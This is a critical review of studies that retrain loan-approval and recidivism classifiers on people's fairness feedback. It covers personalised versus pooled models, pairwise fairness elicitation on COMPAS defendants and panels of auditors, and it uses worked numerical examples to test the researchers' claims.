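Each person's feedback can have a large effect even when the average gain is small. If DPR rises by 10% in one person's model and falls by 8% in another's, the average gain is 1%, but the two models now treat applicants very differently. Smaller average gains are therefore consistent with the revision's conclusion that feedback has stronger effects in personalised models.

Taka and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster participants by how their feedback had changed the group measures. In the largest cluster, people's models improved considerably for gender, and a few also improved for marital status or age. Models in the next largest cluster improved about as much for gender, but every one got worse for age. Those in the smallest cluster improved slightly for gender and age but got worse for marital status. The researchers describe this cluster's members as the few who made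 fairness worse in all respects on average, which is hard to reconcile with the improvements for gender and age.

In the 2023 results, most people's feedback worsened DPR and AOD for marital status and age when each person had a separate model, but pooling everyone's feedback in one model improved both metrics. The researchers suggest this may be a "wisdom of the crowd" effect, in which people's random errors cancel out.

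The reweighting may explain it just as well. In a personalised model, half of the weight may rest on a handful of applications, and the trees will fit those closely whatever the person's idea of fairness. The global model spreads the same total weight over many more applications. A developer could test this by reversing the decisions on a few randomly chosen applications, giving them half of the weight and retraining. If these models also got worse for marital status and age, the weighting would be the cause, rather than anyone's idea of fairness.

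The study also leaves open whether each personalised model's decisions became fairer in the eyes of the person whose feedback shaped it. The researchers evaluated the models on accuracy and standard fairness measures, but did not show each one to that person. A model can score worse on DPR and still match the person's views more closely.

### Cars and jobs

The weight changes give some idea of what those views were. These are the ten features that participants adjusted most often:

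| Feature | Participants | Average suggested change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Car ownership | 34 | −397% |
| Gender | 23 | −357% |
| Years employed | 23 | +188% |
| Type of income | 22 | +36% |
| Type of housing | 20 | +151% |
| Total income | 18 | Infinite |
| Education | 18 | −260% |
| Occupation | 18 | +204% |
| Marital status | 17 | +189% |
| Age | 17 | +99% |

Far more participants changed the weight of car ownership than of any other attribute, although no standard list of protected attributes includes it. Fewer than half of the participants changed the weight of any given protected attribute. These counts are more informative than the average sizes of the changes, because a few extreme slider positions can dominate an average. Total income originally had a weight of zero, so any increase is infinite in percentage terms.

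Most of the other features on the list concern work, income or housing. Taka and colleagues infer that participants may have been judging whether applicants could afford their loans, as the people in Nakao and colleagues' workshops often did. If so, they would consider a long record of employment a better reason than a car for approving or refusing someone. Any improvements in DPR or AOD would then be side effects, or "happy accidents", as the 2023 version calls them.

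The directions of the changes support this reading. On average, participants wanted gender to count for less and marital status and age to count for more. Their "unfair" marks followed a similar pattern in the personalised models, where the group measures mostly improved for gender and got worse for marital status and age. Participants may have thought age and marital status were relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. If so, the personalised models changed in the direction they wanted, and that change appeared as a loss on the group measures.

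### Feedback that worsens every measure

Some participants' feedback made the model worse on most or all of the measures the researchers computed. The 2023 version calls this "poor" feedback and suggests discarding the personalised models that do harm before training an overall model on the rest. The revision warns that a "bad actor" could deliberately make a model less fair. It says a developer would need to define bad feedback, identify the people who keep giving it, and decide whether to ignore all of their marks or only some. Taka and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on the choice of fairness measure.

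Another invented case shows why that dependence is a serious problem. Suppose a model approves 48 of 100 applicants under 30 and 60 of 100 older ones, for a DPR of 0.80. One participant agrees with the customer who thought four months in a job was too short a record to lend on, and marks as unfair every approval of someone who has been in their job for less than a year. After retraining, the model refuses 12 of the younger applicants it used to approve and three of the older ones. The DPR falls to 36 ÷ 57, or 0.63, which makes the feedback look bad. But the participant applied the same rule to both age groups, and it excluded more of the younger applicants. No decision has changed for applicants with at least a year in their job, so conditional statistical parity for that group is the same as before.

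Feedback that worsens every measure on a list is no different in principle, because somebody chose which measures to include. In this study, the list covered standard measures for three protected attributes, while the participants paid most attention to car ownership. A person who judges loans by affordability could worsen every score even if they gave all their feedback carefully.

Filtering by results would also make the exercise circular. If a developer keeps only the feedback that raises DPR, the final model will probably have a higher DPR, but much of the increase will come from the filter. A developer who is sure that DPR is the right measure could impose it as a constraint without asking anyone. In this study, filtering on DPR for gender would exclude the participants who disagreed with the developer, about a quarter of the total.

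Developers still need some protection against bad feedback. People paid for 20 minutes of work may click at random, and others may misreport their views to pull a pooled model their way. Checking the quality of answers can catch carelessness without favouring any measure. For example, a developer can show someone the same application twice, or ask for a reason and see whether it fits the person's other marks. The participant who objects to short employment would pass both tests, while someone clicking at random would probably fail them.

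A lender may also have a legal duty to keep approval rates within certain limits. It can meet that duty by constraining the final model, whatever feedback went into it. The objector's marks then stay in the training data, and the lender can tell the objector where the law overrides those marks.

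## Feedback from 66 people who watched their own models change

For a second study, Taka and colleagues recruited 66 people and retrained a separate model for each of them as they gave feedback. After every judgement, participants saw their model's new decisions and fairness scores, and they could take the judgement back if they disliked the result. The 58 people in the first loan study never saw how their feedback changed the model. The researchers later pooled the 66 people's feedback into global models, as they had done in the first study.

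### A model that changes after every judgement

The data again came from Home Credit, with the same 49 features, but the researchers trained the model on only 10,000 records and tested it on 1,000. Participants had 20 minutes to work through a list of 100 applications. For each one, they could mark the model's decision as unfair, move sliders to change the weights of features, or both. This time they could not mark a decision as fair. Once they confirmed, they could not judge that application again. The system then retrained the model on the original records plus every application that person had marked so far, with the outcomes of the marked applications reversed.

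The screen showed the new accuracy, the DPR and AOD for gender, age and marital status, and bar charts of how many people in each group the model approved and refused. For attributes with more than two groups, the scores compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates. The decisions on the remaining applications also changed. An undo button reversed the latest judgement, but Taka and colleagues do not report how often people used it.

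With live retraining, participants can end up marking different models' decisions. Suppose a participant marks the refusal of a 23-year-old shop assistant as unfair. Her retrained model approves more young applicants, including a 22-year-old student who wants to borrow five times his income, and she marks that approval as unfair too. Her second mark corrects a side effect of her first and concerns a decision the original model never made. Another participant, whose model still refuses the student, may mark that refusal as unfair. When the researchers pool the feedback, the student's application appears once with the label "refuse" and once with "approve". In the first study, "unfair" marks could not contradict each other like this, because everyone judged the same model's decisions.

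All this assumes that the researchers reversed the model's decision. They write that they flipped each application's "target value", as in the first study, where the applications had no recorded outcomes and the model's predictions took their place. The second study's records did include outcomes. If the software reversed those instead, then when a participant objected to the refusal of someone who had repaid, it would add another "refuse" label, the opposite of what the participant wanted. The original model was wrong about three applications in ten, so this would matter a great deal.

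### What participants wanted and what they changed

Before the task, participants chose the statement that best described how they would judge fairness in lending. Thirty-one of the 66 chose "People should be treated the same whether they are protected by law or not". Another 25 chose a statement that groups protected by law should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine chose one about treating similar people the same way. Taka and colleagues match the first statement to counterfactual fairness, the second to group measures such as DPR and AOD, and the third to individual fairness.

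The statement about treating people the same only loosely matches counterfactual fairness (CF). It could mean ignoring gender, but someone who wants equal approval rates for men and women might choose it too. If the match is right, the screen left out the measure that mattered to the largest number of participants. The researchers had chosen DPR and AOD because both improved in the first study, and they added CF to their analysis because of the answers to this question. Showing a CF score from the start would have been reasonable, since CF was also the most common choice in the credit study by Luo and colleagues.

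Participants paid more attention to age than in the first study. They changed the weight of age most often (44 people), followed by income (39) and years in current employment (33). Only 26 changed the weight of gender and 23 that of marital status. Taka and colleagues write that the 44 wanted age to count for less, but its weight fell by just 1.5% on average, which could also happen if some people lowered it and others raised it. For gender, the average change was infinite, which means that at least one participant raised the weight from zero.

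When the researchers asked how people had checked the model's fairness, 39 responses mentioned the bar charts, 36 the DPR and 29 the AOD, and 35 described looking through applications and judging by intuition. Many participants apparently combined the scores with their own impressions of individual cases.

### Global and personalised results

The table compares global and personalised models trained either on marks alone or on marks plus weight changes. The figures for the personalised models are averages over all participants. A plus sign means an improvement, even for AOD, where lower is better.

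| Measure | Original value | Global, marks | Global, marks and weights | Personalised, marks | Personalised, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, gender | 0.85 | −2.0% | −7.9% | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| DPR, marital status | 0.71 | +4.7% | −2.8% | −0.3% | 0.0% |
| DPR, age | 0.68 | −7.5% | −22.9% | −6.9% | −5.6% |
| AOD, gender | 0.14 | −16.8% | −45.9% | −6.1% | −5.2% |
| AOD, marital status | 0.24 | +4.5% | +2.0% | +0.2% | +2.8% |
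| AOD, age | 0.34 | −13.3% | −23.8% | +5.1% | +6.8% |
| CF, gender | 0.88 | +0.9% | −0.2% | −1.0% | −0.7% |
| CF, marital status | 0.92 | +0.8% | +1.8% | +1.3% | +1.2% |
| CF, age | 0.85 | −1.2% | +0.2% | +2.2% | +2.2% |

The global and personalised models contrast most sharply in AOD for age. Pooling everyone's marks widened the gap from 0.34 to 0.39, and adding the weight changes widened it to 0.42. The personalised models narrowed it to 0.32 on average. With marks and weights, most participants' models greatly narrowed the gap, but some greatly widened it.

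The model built from everyone's feedback did worse on age than most of the personalised models, the reverse of the "wisdom of the crowd" effect that the researchers suggested after the first study. This is possibly because participants were correcting 66 different models, and a mark that helped one of them may have been wrong for the pooled model. It could also be chance. Either way, the two studies together give developers no reason to expect pooled feedback to be fairer by these measures.

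Whether the personalised models became fairer on age depends on the measure, as their average AOD improved while their average DPR got worse. DPR is a ratio, whereas AOD averages differences, so the two can diverge if a model becomes stricter with everyone. Suppose a model approves 51% of the youngest applicants and 75% of the oldest, for a DPR of 0.68 and a gap of 24 percentage points. If the rates fall to 41% and 64%, the gap shrinks to 23 points, but the DPR falls to 0.64. Taka and colleagues do not report overall approval rates, so it is unclear whether the personalised models became stricter. That would fit Nakao and colleagues' earlier finding that most "unfair" marks were on approvals.

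Participants could see the DPR for all three attributes throughout the session, yet it got worse in most columns of the table and clearly improved in only one. They may not have been trying to raise it, or they may not have known how. A comparison group that gave feedback without seeing the scores would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The first study cannot serve as that group because its model had different training data and started with much worse scores.

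Taka and colleagues interpret the global results too favourably. They describe the losses for gender as slight and say that its DPR remains above 0.8, but it fell to 0.78 with marks and weights. They also report an average improvement of 2.77% for marital status, but this average covers only the five global figures that improved. Including the sixth, a 2.8% fall in DPR, lowers the average to 1.8%. They conclude that the approach improved AOD and CF, although AOD improved in only six of the 12 cells.

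Some of these changes also involve very few decisions. With 1,000 test applications, the 0.8% gain in CF for marital status is about seven decisions. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.2% with marks alone and to 68.0% with marks and weights, which is seven and 19 more errors than the original model made.

### Are the effects stronger in personalised models?

For DPR and AOD, the global model changed more on average than the personalised models in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For CF, the personalised models changed more in five of the six comparisons, but by two percentage points at most. These results mostly contradict Taka and colleagues' statement, in their discussion of future work, that effects in personalised models are "much stronger" because the global models contain many repeated training cases.

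An average is a poor measure of strength, though, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. A better measure would average the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction. The researchers do not calculate this, but they plot each participant's change for one of the two methods and describe large shifts both ways in AOD for age, which suggests that the result would be much higher than 7%.

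Averaging the personalised models' changes would make them look smaller even if nobody disagreed. Retraining a model on slightly different data moves its scores a little by chance. If chance typically moved one model's AOD by 10%, it would move the average of 66 independent models by only about 1.2% (10 divided by the square root of 66). A global model's score would still typically move by the full 10%, because it is a single model. Comparing one global change with an average of 66 personal ones therefore makes the personalised models look steadier than they are individually.

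The researchers' method of summarising each session may shrink the personalised figures further. In the first study, they used a running average of each personalised model's scores after every judgement, but only the final score for the global model. If ten judgements each raise DPR by one percentage point, the model ends ten points higher, but its average over the ten steps is only 5.5 points higher. For the second study, they refer back to this method without restating it, so the same mismatch probably applies. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even if every personalised average for DPR and AOD were twice as large, the global model would still have changed more in nine of the 12 comparisons.

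The researchers' explanation, that cases were repeated, is only partly convincing. Many people judged the same applications, as in the first study. But if 20 of them mark the same refusal as unfair, the 20 "approve" labels act like one label with 20 times the weight, which a model will follow closely. Repetition means the feedback covers fewer kinds of applicant, but it weakens the feedback's effect only when the labels conflict, as they do for the student in the example.

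The statement is true of one person's influence, because each person supplies all the feedback for their own model but on average only one sixty-sixth of it for the global model. It is also true in that some people's models moved a long way, in opposite directions. It is not true of the average change, and the published averages are not enough to tell whether a typical personalised model ended up further from the original than the global model did.

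It is also unclear how much of the movement reflects participants' ideas of fairness. Taka and colleagues describe no control with random label changes in either study, so some of the movement may come from the retraining method itself. The CF results for age give some reason to suspect this, because almost every participant's model improved by a similarly small amount, even though participants had different notions of fairness and could not see a CF score.

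### Twenty minutes and too much information

Participants found the task hard. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire scored here from 1 to 21, their average scores were 17.2 for mental demand, 17.0 for effort and 14.3 for time pressure. They called the interface complex or confusing in 21 responses, complained of too much information and too little time in 17, and praised the interface as easy or clear in 11. Anyone who tried to judge all 100 applications had 12 seconds for each, including the time it took to see what the previous judgement had changed.

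Taka and colleagues recommend giving people at least an hour. A hurried mark may record a first impression that the person would drop after reading the file properly, and a personalised model would keep it. To use the undo button well, people also need time to read the new scores. DPR improves as it approaches 1, but AOD improves as it approaches 0, so someone who thinks a higher AOD is better may undo the judgements that narrowed the gap.

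Such misreadings may be common. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers understood a dashboard with four fairness measures for an algorithm that suggests job vacancies. The researchers had invented the data and built in biases, so they knew the right answers. Participants spent an average of 17 minutes on three tasks, close to the 20 minutes in the loan study.

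In one task, participants picked an attribute and named the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. Of the 70 answers, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 were too unclear to count, often because the participant wrote "gender" instead of a group such as women. On a separate test of how the measures and the overall score worked, the median result was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. Many people could therefore identify the most disadvantaged group without understanding the numbers behind it.

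Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the dashboard correlated at 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness measures, but at only 0.26 with their test results. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Verheyden and colleagues compared possible predictors of whether people named the right group, including confidence and test results, and only time on the task was significant. That supports a longer session, but careful people may simply take longer, in which case an extra 40 minutes would help everyone else less.

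Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving more weight to people who pass a comprehension test when a developer combines preferences into a shared policy. This is fairer than discarding feedback that lowers DPR, because a test of facts does not favour any particular result. It makes most sense when people choose between fairness measures, and less sense for marks on loan applications, since nobody needs to understand AOD to object to a refusal. Weighting those marks by test results would also shift influence from the people a model affects to people who are good with numbers.

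Writing the test is also harder than it sounds. Verheyden and colleagues give the belief that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair as an example of a mistake. But their impact ratio divides a group's rate of suggested vacancies by the most privileged group's rate, so a higher value means a smaller gap, as with the DPR. By that definition, the belief is correct. A developer who used this as a test question would mark down the participants who had understood the measure.

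### From 66 models to one

Taka and colleagues end by asking how best to integrate personalised models and feedback into a global model when people's fairness perceptions conflict. The choice of method can reverse a decision even when the people and their opinions stay the same. Suppose five of the 66 participants mark a refusal as unfair, while the other 61 read the file and accept the decision. Pooling the marks gives the global model five "approve" labels for that applicant and no "refuse" labels, which pushes it towards approval. If the 66 personalised models vote instead, five will probably approve the loan and 61 will probably refuse it, unless their owners' other marks have changed the models' decisions.

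The team's later work has focused on finding out what people want before anyone retrains a model. Luo and colleagues asked 18 people to write their own fairness criteria in sessions of about 95 minutes each, with a researcher there to help. Participants used a prototype to choose features, define groups and set thresholds. If the prototype did not support a criterion, the researchers programmed it on the spot, and participants could immediately see whether the model met it.

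One participant wanted foreign workers and other applicants to have the same chance of being wrongly rated as good credit, but only among people with short loans. A developer could not have learned that rule from "unfair" marks alone, however many there were. Criteria like this would give a developer clear rules to combine, and 13 of the 18 participants also set priorities among their own criteria. But Luo and colleagues used the criteria to assess a fixed model, kept each person's criteria separate, and did not test a way of merging them.

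Work on related problems offers some techniques, but none of it starts from personalised models like those in the loan studies. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines Reconcile, a procedure that corrects the predictions of two models that disagree. In one experiment, the researchers gave one model random predictions for a minority group. After the procedure, that model performed almost as well for the group as the better model did.

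The procedure assumes there is a true answer, and the paper treats fairness as accuracy for the minority group. For loans, the true answer would be the repayment record. But someone who objects to a refusal may accept that the applicant was likely to default and still think the model should not have counted the applicant's age. Correcting that person's model against the repayment records would remove the objection from it.

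*CRAFT* (2026) deals with federated training, in which several participants, called clients, each use their own data to train a shared model. Each client proposes an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters, and the simplest method averages these updates. The paper defines a client's update as conflicting with the shared update when their inner product is negative, meaning they point in broadly opposite directions.

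To illustrate the test, suppose three loan customers propose changing the weights of age and car ownership by (−3, 0), (−1, −2) and (+1, 0). The average change is (−1, −0.67). Multiplying each customer's two numbers by the matching numbers in the average and adding the results gives inner products of 3, about 2.3 and −1, so the shared update moves the model against the third customer. According to the paper, averaging can raise mean accuracy by favouring the clients who agree with the shared update at the expense of those who conflict with it.

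A developer could use this test to count how many people a global model overrides, a number the loan studies do not report. The test would require a different kind of model, such as logistic regression, because separately trained XGBoost models have no common list of parameters to average. The paper's goal is to make accuracy more equal across clients without lowering the mean. For fairness feedback, that would mean a global model that agrees with each person's marks about equally often. Such a model could spread disappointment more evenly, but it still could not satisfy both people when they want opposite decisions on the same application.

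A developer could try to work out the principles behind each person's feedback and merge those instead of merging models. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) uses a statistical model of choice to describe participants' ratings of a system's fairness to different social groups, from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair). It assumes that each person unconsciously gives different weights to several fairness notions and applies them with some random error. With a similar model for "unfair" marks, a developer might estimate that one participant cares mainly about counterfactual fairness and another mainly about equal approval rates, then look for a compromise between the two. But such a model can only find notions that the developer has listed. If a participant really objects to the weight given to car ownership, the model would treat their feedback as support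 for a listed notion, applied with a lot of random error.

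## Pairwise judgements about criminal defendants

A developer can ask about pairs of people instead of listing fairness notions in advance. Someone looks at two defendants and says whether a model should treat them alike, without having to explain why. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) developed a way to train a model on such answers and tried it with 43 undergraduates. They argue that people often cannot put their idea of fairness into words but can recognise unfairness in a particular case. The method is a version of individual fairness in which the participants decide who counts as similar.

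### What the students judged

The students judged real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had collected their records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. After Jung and colleagues removed incomplete records, 5,829 defendants remained, 46% of whom were rearrested within two years. The records give each defendant's sex, age, race, juvenile offences and number of prior offences, and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

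Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether a model should treat the two alike. The students could not see who was later rearrested, and the researchers gave them no guidance on what fairness means. A student could ignore criminal records, or discount those of minority defendants if they believed the police watch minorities more closely.

The framework also accepts one-directional answers, such as "treat Eric at least as well as Dan", though the study did not use them. People cannot use the framework to say what outcome anyone deserves. Jung and colleagues illustrate the difference between equal and deserved treatment with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. The police had hit him without provocation, which he called unjust but not unfair, because they were doing the same to everyone else. A court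 can likewise satisfy a demand to treat two defendants alike by releasing both or by detaining both. In the loan studies, however, people who marked a refusal "unfair" were asking for an approval.

### From answers to a model

The training method looks for the most accurate model that respects people's answers, with some leeway. Let p(i) be the probability that the model gives defendant i the favourable label, here "low risk". An ordered pair (i, j) stands for the demand that the model treat j at least as well as i. "Treat them alike" creates two such demands, one in each direction. The problem is then to minimise the error rate subject to two conditions:

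p(i) − p(j) ≤ γ + v(i, j) for every pair

[sum of w(i, j) × v(i, j)] ÷ N ≤ η

The tolerance γ is the difference in treatment that the method allows for any pair, and the violation v(i, j) is any difference beyond that. The weight w(i, j) is the share of participants who made the demand, N is the number of ordered pairs they considered, and η is the total budget for violations. A violation of a given size uses nine times as much of the budget if nine in ten participants made the demand as it does if one in ten did.

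Suppose ten people judge two defendants, Dan and Eric. Seven say the model must treat Eric at least as well as Dan, and three say the reverse. According to the records, the police rearrested Eric but not Dan, so the most accurate model rates Dan as low risk and Eric as high risk. If the gap is Dan's probability of a low-risk rating minus Eric's, a model's expected error rate on the two defendants is (1 − gap) ÷ 2.

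| Tolerance γ | Budget η | Largest allowed gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | No constraints | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the budget allows a violation of 0.2, because 0.7 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.07. If only three people had made the demand that raises the error rate, the same budget would allow a violation of 0.47, and the error rate would fall to 0.17. The weights determine how much of the budget it takes to overrule a group, but they do not guarantee that the majority's demand is met. With a budget of 0.28, the model can ignore the seven people's demand completely.

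The accurate model already favours Dan, so satisfying the three people who favour him does not reduce accuracy. The two groups' demands are compatible even when no violations are allowed, because a model that treats everyone the same satisfies every possible set of demands. The conflict is between the demands and accuracy. Relabelled loan files, however, can contradict each other, because an application cannot be both approved and refused.

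To find the best model, Jung and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. One trains an ordinary classifier. The other finds pairs of defendants that the classifier treats too differently and raises the penalty on them, and the first then retrains with the new penalties. In the example they show, the process settles after 1,000 rounds. The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds, so p(i) is the chance that defendant i gets the favourable label.

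### What one student's answers cost

Jung and colleagues first trained a separate model on each student's answers. They set the violation budget to zero and varied the tolerance. Without constraints, the error rate was 0.32. For some students, the model could remove most of the unfairness they saw with only a slight increase in error. For others, the error rate rose in proportion to each reduction in unfairness, up to 0.5, which is no better than a coin flip.

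The figure of 0.5 overstates the worst case. A model that predicts nobody will be rearrested treats everyone alike, so it satisfies every student, and it is wrong only about the 46% who were rearrested. The best model's error rate therefore cannot exceed 0.46, whatever the students answer. The higher figure must come from the training procedure, which uses a heuristic and does not always find the best model.

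At a tolerance of 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints a student imposed and the error rate was about 0.69, which leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained. Among students with about 16 constraints, error rates still differed by nearly eight percentage points.

The number of constraints linking a defendant who was rearrested with one who was not correlated with error at only 0.489, although these constraints might seem the most likely to raise error. This is probably because a model with an error rate of 0.32 already fails to distinguish many such defendants, so requiring it to treat them alike does not add error. A constraint raises error more when the two defendants differ in something the model relies on, such as the number of prior offences.

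The increase in error also depends on the type of model. Fifty pairs contain at most 100 defendants, less than 2% of the records. A model that could make exceptions for individual defendants could satisfy any student by changing only those predictions, which would raise its error rate by less than two percentage points. But Jung and colleagues used simple linear rules, which cannot change the prediction for one defendant without changing it for similar ones.

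That rigidity is useful, because a student who links two defendants presumably wants similar defendants linked too. Jung and colleagues also proved that a model that respects people's demands on a large enough sample will nearly respect them on new cases, and that a simpler class of models needs a smaller sample. However, the student study's results all come from the defendants used in training.

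### All the students together

The 43 students imposed 1,432 constraints. Enforcing all of them increased the error rate as much as enforcing only those of the most demanding student. Jung and colleagues then set the tolerance to zero and gradually raised the budget. The error rate returned to its unconstrained level of 0.32 when the average violation reached about 25%. The researchers take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints accounted for all the difficulty.

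Any set of constraints can be divided into those the most accurate model already satisfies, which don't reduce accuracy, and those it breaks, which account for all the lost accuracy. Whether 25% is low depends on how often the model would break constraints chosen at random. A model that labels 40% of defendants as high risk gives different labels to the two defendants in 48% of random pairs. If each "treat alike" answer counts as one constraint, the students agreed with the most accurate model much more than chance would predict.

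But each of those answers creates two requirements, one in each direction, and a model that treats the two defendants differently breaks only one of them. If the 1,432 constraints include both directions, breaking a quarter of them means going against half of the students' answers, which is about what chance would produce. Jung and colleagues do not say whether they counted both directions.

### Whose constraints the model drops

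The method's weights are supposed to protect widely shared demands, but they could hardly do that in this study. The records contain about 17 million possible pairs, and the 43 students saw 2,150 in total. If the software drew each student's pairs separately, probably no two students judged the same pair. Each constraint would then have the support of only one student, and the data could not show whether the others agreed.

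With equal weights, accuracy alone determines which constraints the model violates. It drops those that would cause the most errors if enforced, where an error is a prediction that conflicts with the arrest records. This is a serious problem for the student who discounts minority defendants' records because of heavier policing. That student links defendants whose records differ, and the model relies on those differences. The later arrests that define an error may reflect the same policing, so the model would violate the student's constraints on the basis of data the student distrusts.

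The violated constraints may also be spread unevenly among the students. A quarter of 1,432 is 358 constraints, which could be about eight from each student or every constraint from about 11 of them. Jung and colleagues do not report which is closer. A developer could prevent the second outcome by setting a separate limit on violations for each person, though this would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

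Jung and colleagues also compared the students' idea of fairness with a standard group measure. When the researchers enforced the students' answers more strictly, the gap in false positive rates between African-American and white defendants tended to shrink. The relationship was much weaker for other racial groups. Strict enforcement pushes a model towards treating everyone the same, which would remove the gap whatever the students thought about race, so the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that they cared about racial bias.

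### Panels of auditors

In the student study, people answered before training and never saw the model's decisions. Another line of research has people check decisions as the model makes them. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) uses a single auditor, who looks at each batch of decisions and points out one pair of people that the model treated too differently. The auditor never has to say how similar any two people are.

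But people may disagree about whom to trust as the only auditor. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) replaces the auditor with a panel whose members may disagree. It also addresses a practical problem that courts share with lenders. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if it releases the defendant.

In Bechavod and Roth's model, each auditor has a private view of how differently two people may be treated, and objects when the actual difference exceeds that amount plus a tolerance. A pair counts as a violation if at least a certain share of the auditors object. Bechavod and Roth write this share as γ, but Jung and colleagues use γ for the tolerance, so this report calls the share q.

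Suppose five auditors review two defendants, and the model gives one a 0.80 chance of release and the other 0.50. The auditors object to gaps above these levels, tolerance included:

| Auditor | Objects to gaps above | Objects to 0.30? | Value of q at which this auditor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.10 | Yes | 0.2 |
| Bill | 0.15 | Yes | 0.4 |
| Carla | 0.25 | Yes | 0.6 |
| David | 0.35 | No | 0.8 |
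| Emma | 0.55 | No | 1 |

Three of the five members object, so the gap counts as a violation if q is 0.6 or less and is acceptable if q is 0.8 or more. When q is 0.2, a single objection is enough, which gives every member a veto over the model's decisions. When q is 1, all five must object.

Bechavod and Roth proved that for any given pair, the panel's verdict matches that of one particular member. With q at 0.6, that member is Carla. If she objects, so do Amy and Bill, who are stricter, and if she does not, there are at most two objections. The strictest auditor decides when one objection is enough, and the most lenient decides when everyone must object. Unanimity therefore lets Emma alone block a complaint that the other four share, though it may sound like the more consensual rule.

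The deciding member can change from pair to pair. Amy may be strict about age and lenient about prior offences, while Emma is the opposite. The panel can therefore end up with a standard that none of its members holds.

The auditors do the same work whatever the value of q, so a developer can use one set of reports to compare several values. A lower value rules out more models and usually reduces accuracy. The comparison would show a court how much accuracy is lost at each level of protection, but the court would still have to choose a level.

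### Giving some members more power

A simple count treats all auditors as equals. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extended the results to any rule under which an extra objection never turns a violation into a non-violation. For example, the rule could be that a violation occurs if one particular auditor objects or if at least four of the five do. A rule that required exactly one objection would not qualify, because a second objection would remove the violation. The panel and its rule may also change with every batch of decisions.

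The verdict on each pair still matches that of one member. Under the rule just described, the largest acceptable gap would be 0.10 if Amy had the special power, 0.15 if Bill had it and 0.25 if Carla had it. It would be 0.35 if David or Emma had it, because four objections are enough even if Emma doesn't object. For instance, a court could use such a rule to give more power to someone who represents defendants.

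Most rules require auditors to do more than point out one pair. Suppose a rule requires three objections to a pair, and all five auditors object to the same pair, but each also objects to a different second pair. If they report only their second pairs, no pair gets more than one objection and the panel misses a unanimous complaint. Auditors without a veto therefore have to report every pair they object to. A batch of 20 defendants contains 190 pairs, and people in the second loan study struggled with 100 applications in 20 minutes, so large batches would probably be impractical.

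### What the guarantees promise

Both papers on panels prove that, in the long run, the model makes few more errors than the best fixed model that the panel would have accepted throughout, and that violations occur in a shrinking share of batches. For T batches, the bound on violations for Bechavod and Roth's computationally efficient algorithm grows as T to the power 41/45. Bechavod lowered the power to 5/6. If one ignores the other factors in the formulas, this lowers the bound for a million batches from about 293,000 batches with a violation to 100,000.

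Those factors are large. Bechavod's bound is also multiplied by the batch size to the power 4.5, divided by the tolerance, which comes to about 450 with two people per batch and a tolerance of 0.05. The bound then allows a violation in every batch for roughly the first nine quadrillion batches. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but neither paper tests its algorithm on real decisions or real auditors. The theorems show that learning from a divided panel is possible in principle, but they give little indication of how a court's model would behave in its first years.

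The accuracy guarantee is also relative to the models the panel accepts. If every member has a veto and one objects to any difference in treatment, the only acceptable models treat everyone in a batch alike. An algorithm could match the best of these models and still be useless for predicting who will reoffend.

The guarantees also do not cover pairs of people in different batches. If similar defendants appear on Monday and Tuesday, the model may treat them differently without violating the guarantees. Bechavod cites earlier work showing that requiring consistency over time can make the extra errors grow in proportion to the number of batches.

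Even within a batch, the guarantees apply only to the probabilities of outcomes. Bechavod and Roth give an example in which a model tosses a coin to choose between two rules, each of which favours a different person. Both people have a 0.5 chance of the good outcome, so the auditor does not object, but only one of them gets it on each toss. A defendant who stays in jail while a similar one goes home may still feel unfairly treated, even though their odds were equal.

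### When people judge the same pairs

The students almost certainly judged different pairs, so the student study could not measure agreement. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) had several people judge each pair. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants, and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants, with race left off all the files. Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The results were 0.549 and 0.512, so the annotators agreed much more than chance would predict, but far from always. Shah then took a majority vote on each pair and used the results to fit one measure of similarity for each group of defendants.

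In a separate study of how large a difference in risk scores is acceptable between similar defendants, thirty Black and thirty white respondents judged 200 pairs each. The typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of 0.039, compared with 0.063 for the typical white respondent. The evidence for a real difference between the two groups is weak, and Shah does not claim one. In another summary of the same answers, the middle half of the Black respondents ranged from 0.020 to 0.100 and the middle half of the white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178. Opinions varied much more within each group than the medians differed between groups, so asking one representative of each race would be a poor substitute for asking more people.

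Enforcing these standards reduced accuracy much less than in the student study. When Shah trained a model with the respondents' tolerances instead of a looser 0.10 for everyone, the share of violations fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. This is probably because the constraints apply only to defendants who are similar under the fitted measure, and an accurate model already tends to give such people similar scores. In the student study, participants could link any two defendants, however different their records.

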